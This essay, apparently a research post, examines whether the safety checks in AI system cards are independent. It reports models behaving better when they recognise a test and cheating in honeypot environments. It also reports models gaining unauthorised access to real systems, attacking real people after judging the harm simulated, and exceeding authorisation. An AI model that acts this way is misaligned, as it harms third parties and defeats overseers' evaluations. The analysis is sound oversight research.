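The results of these checks are not enough to judge how independent they are. The table lists what Anthropic discloses about the checks in the card's summary and introduction, along with METR's account of its own work. The details about interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), which quotes the card for the 5.2 models. "Not stated" means not stated in these sources, as the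 card's later chapters describe the checks at greater length.

| Line of evidence | Designer | Model that wrote or graded it | Definition of bad behaviour | Version tested | Other results the assessors had seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Final, unless the card specifies another | Not stated |
| Red teams | Anthropic and outsiders | Not stated | Not stated | Varied for outsiders | Not stated |
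| Monitoring of internal use | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Interpretability | Anthropic | An AI judge, model not stated | A short description of each internal state | Not stated | Transcripts of the audit |
| Outside testing by METR | METR | Not stated | None, as METR tested research ability | Not stated for 5.1, early version for 5.2 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview |

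Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, so many of them probably reflect one company's view of misbehaviour. If the audit took its definition of bad behaviour from the constitution that guides Claude's training, it would miss any bad behaviour the constitution leaves out. Tests built from OpenAI's Model Spec would have the same problem with that document's omissions. Relying on a shared document can cause shared errors, but it doesn't have to, and the constitution may cover the dangers that matter.

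Claude itself reviewed the alignment assessment, and the card includes its review. AI judges often share mistakes with related models, so such a review is probably better at finding unsupported claims than at finding a fault that Claude models don't recognise.

### Agreement about faults

Several checks found Mythos 5.1 going beyond what it was allowed to do. In the audit, it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In internal use, it sometimes overstated what a user had authorised. The outside partner saw it read files beyond its sandbox.

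A shared blind spot can't explain why these checks agree on a fault, because it could only make them miss one. Dependence is a bigger problem for the reassuring findings, such as the absence of sandbagging, since several checks could all have missed the same thing.

The checks do not always agree. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, had the best audit score of any model to date. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of coding and computer use, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Both results can be right, because the audit covers many kinds of behaviour. The difference is weak evidence that the checks are not redundant.

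Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies more directly on combining evidence. It concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It supports this with four weaker claims:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training processes suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
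- It is somewhat unlikely that the specific training processes behind these models produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one if each would fail from a different cause, but the first and last may fail from the same one. If Anthropic judged its earlier models with similar audits, a kind of misalignment that the audits cannot detect would have been missed in those models too. Years of ordinary use provide some separate evidence about the earlier models, though mainly about faults that ordinary use reveals. The claim about specific training processes seems less vulnerable to this problem because it concerns how the models were made.

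### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could do well in the audit, red-teaming and external tests, even if the testers never spoke to one another. Adding new testers may not solve this problem, because it comes from the model.

Suppose a flawed model has a 40% chance of recognising a test and always passes when it does. Otherwise, each test misses the flaw 10% of the time. The model's chance of passing several tests then depends heavily on whether recognition varies from one test to the next, or whether 40% of flawed models recognise every test and the others recognise none.

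| Evidence | Flawed models that pass, if recognition varies by test | Flawed models that pass, if they recognise every test or none |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 46% | 46% |
| Three tests | 9.7% | 40.1% |
| Six tests | 0.9% | 40.0% |
| Three tests and monitoring of real work | 4.9% | 20.0% |

The last row assumes that monitoring misses half of all flaws, whether or not the model recognises tests. That makes it a much worse check than a test the model does not recognise. But when each model recognises either every test or none, monitoring halves the number of flawed models that pass, while adding three more tests barely reduces it.

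Anthropic's monitoring of internal use has the advantage of observing mostly real work, but staff may never give the model a task that would expose a dangerous flaw. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### How often awareness affects behaviour

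To measure evaluation awareness, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and an AI judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's internal activity links awareness of a test to a particular choice. According to cheema, Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

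The 43% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 would have misbehaved in that share of scenarios, because awareness may have influenced a harmless choice, such as whether to remark that a situation looked artificial. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, and that unclear wording makes even the 43% hard to interpret.

As a rough estimate, suppose awareness removed all misbehaviour from 43% of the scenarios, and those scenarios were otherwise typical. The audit would then detect only 57% of the misbehaviour it should, and the true rate would be about 1.75 times the measured one.

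This would also distort comparisons between models. If Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5 misbehaved equally often when unaware they were being tested, Mythos 5.2 would still appear to misbehave about 16% less often, just because it recognised more tests. For Mythos 5.1 the difference would be about 4%, so the growth in measured awareness hardly affects its comparison with Opus 5.

The distortion could be much larger if the scenarios a model recognises as tests are mainly those in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. This is plausible, because a very tempting scenario may also look contrived. The measurement may also miss some awareness. The Risk Report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

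Another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested the effect on behaviour. The experiment used a honeypot in which models could cheat. In some runs, peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
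| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often when told about the benchmark, while Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely changed. But Anthropic's measure of awareness rose only from 35% to 43% between the two versions. The share of transcripts that show awareness may therefore be a poor guide to how much awareness changes a model's behavior.

On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next-best model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a benchmark task that had exploitable flaws but was not a honeypot. peralice's impression is that, outside honeypots, the two models lie and exploit weak grading about equally often. If so, part of the improvement from 30% to 10% comes from Fable 5.2 recognising honeypots.

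peralice did this work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from waiting for it to notice one. Developers could get better evidence by running many realistic scenarios with and without such a sentence. This would be more informative than comparing transcripts in which a model was aware with those in which it was not, because the two groups may contain different kinds of scenario.

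### When a model thinks the harm is simulated

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved, so the four incidents are not independent evidence of how often Claude does this.

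Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. The researchers recreated the situation in simulations to find out why.

Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, but the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

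Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If an assessor is reassured by good behaviour in tests but excuses bad behaviour because the model thought the situation was simulated, no test result can count against the model.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model may recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would miss this, but an interpretability tool might detect it. Such tools could also help where training has altered the written reasoning, as in Google's run, if the training has not altered the model's internal activity in the same way.

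This evidence is only partly separate from the rest. The investigator in Anthropic's measurement works from audit transcripts, so if no audit scenario brings out a danger, it will probably be missing from the internal evidence too. An AI judge then interprets the investigator's findings, and it may share blind spots with the model under test. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, reading internal activity did not make checks more independent.

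Jack Lindsey described the state of these tools in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in December 2026. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses monitors built on this work in production. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

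Such tools could still be valuable as a secondary check. In the earlier example, a tool that exposed half of the flawed models that recognise every test would cut the share of flawed models that pass from 40% to 20%. Monitoring real work achieves the same reduction, and further tests that the models also recognise would achieve far less. The tool would lose some of this value if Anthropic used its readings as a training signal.

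### What outside testers get from the developer

Outside testers do not have to share a developer's assumptions, but they depend on the developer for access and often for information. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on background knowledge of trends and earlier models, and on information from Anthropic. The information from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of an Anthropic team that studies AI research and development.

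METR also ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic gave METR access to the model for ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible. One test measured how well the model could do open-ended research and write a report on it, and another came from a competition in AI development.

Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos 5.1 automating AI research to be low, and wrote in the card that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". But the two conclusions rest partly on the same evidence. If a faulty grader had lowered the 212 benchmark scores, both organisations might have underestimated the model. METR's own tests had the best chance of exposing such a mistake, so they are the most useful corroboration in its assessment.

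METR's work also does not cover some of the risks in the card. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 mentions METR's testing immediately before the favourable audit result. METR's summary for the model cannot corroborate that result, because METR did not try to assess whether Opus 5.5 had particular alignment properties or to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds (METR, 2026).

METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. Early access gives the developer time to act on what testers find, but later training could change the model. A short repeat test on the final version would show whether the findings still held.

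Anthropic also had some control over how METR reported its results. METR drafted each summary for the system cards, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. This review can correct mistakes and protect confidential information, but it can also soften criticism. METR discloses the arrangement at the top of each summary, so readers can take it into account. They could better judge the effect of the edits if METR also published its first draft or a list of the changes.

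Red teams depend on developers in similar ways. According to Anthropic, outside evaluators may get versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Attacks on an unprotected version show what the model can do, while attacks on the released product show how well its safeguards work. If two teams both report success without saying which version they attacked, their results may measure different things.

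The developer's description of a threat also guides what a red team looks for. A team with two weeks to get weapon instructions out of a model has little reason to report that the model flatters its users. Several teams with the same brief could all miss the same danger, although focusing them on the worst known threats may be the best use of their time. A developer could give most teams a detailed brief and let one choose its own targets.

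### Why testers need inside information

Outside testing would be worse if developers shared nothing. Testers unfamiliar with a model's safeguards could spend ten days rediscovering known weaknesses or attacking a part of the system that no user can reach. They also could not answer some of the most important questions.

In its assessment of Opus 5.5, METR considered whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic. Testing a model cannot settle this question, because the answer also depends on how the company's researchers work. METR later did a separate assessment using much more internal information, and it refers readers to that assessment for its broader understanding of the subject.

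*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that assessment's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. More inside information can therefore help outsiders challenge a company's conclusions. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remained low, but a reviewer who relies on the system card scrutinizes the argument without running any new test of the model.

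Preparing information for an auditor can also reveal mistakes. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging but limited evidence that the search was thorough, because a search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these four beforehand, so they may have been easier to find than unknown incidents.

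An auditor can use inside information and still form its own opinion. It could run some tests and record its conclusions before reading the developer's results, then explain how those results changed its view. This resembles sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories. A larger auditor could instead appoint a case manager to deal with the developer.

### Auditors and the White House accord

METR received no payment for its assessments of the Claude models. This financial independence gives it less reason to please Anthropic, but it does not make METR's errors independent of Anthropic's, because mistakes in Anthropic's data can still affect METR's conclusions. An auditor paid by the developer might hesitate to report bad news to a client. But it might also design its own tests and make quite different mistakes from the developer's, which would make it more likely to notice when the developer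 was wrong.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026 that the law firm Arnold & Porter discusses in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

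Hiring an auditor leaves open who designs the tests, which version of a model the auditor examines, and whether the auditor forms a view before seeing the company's results. The timing may also matter, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are ready. If the auditors check all six companies against those standards, an omission in the standards could affect every audit, just as a mistake in a specification can affect every program written from it. Common standards would still make the companies easier to compare, and auditors could reduce the risk by adding tests that neither the standards nor the company suggested.
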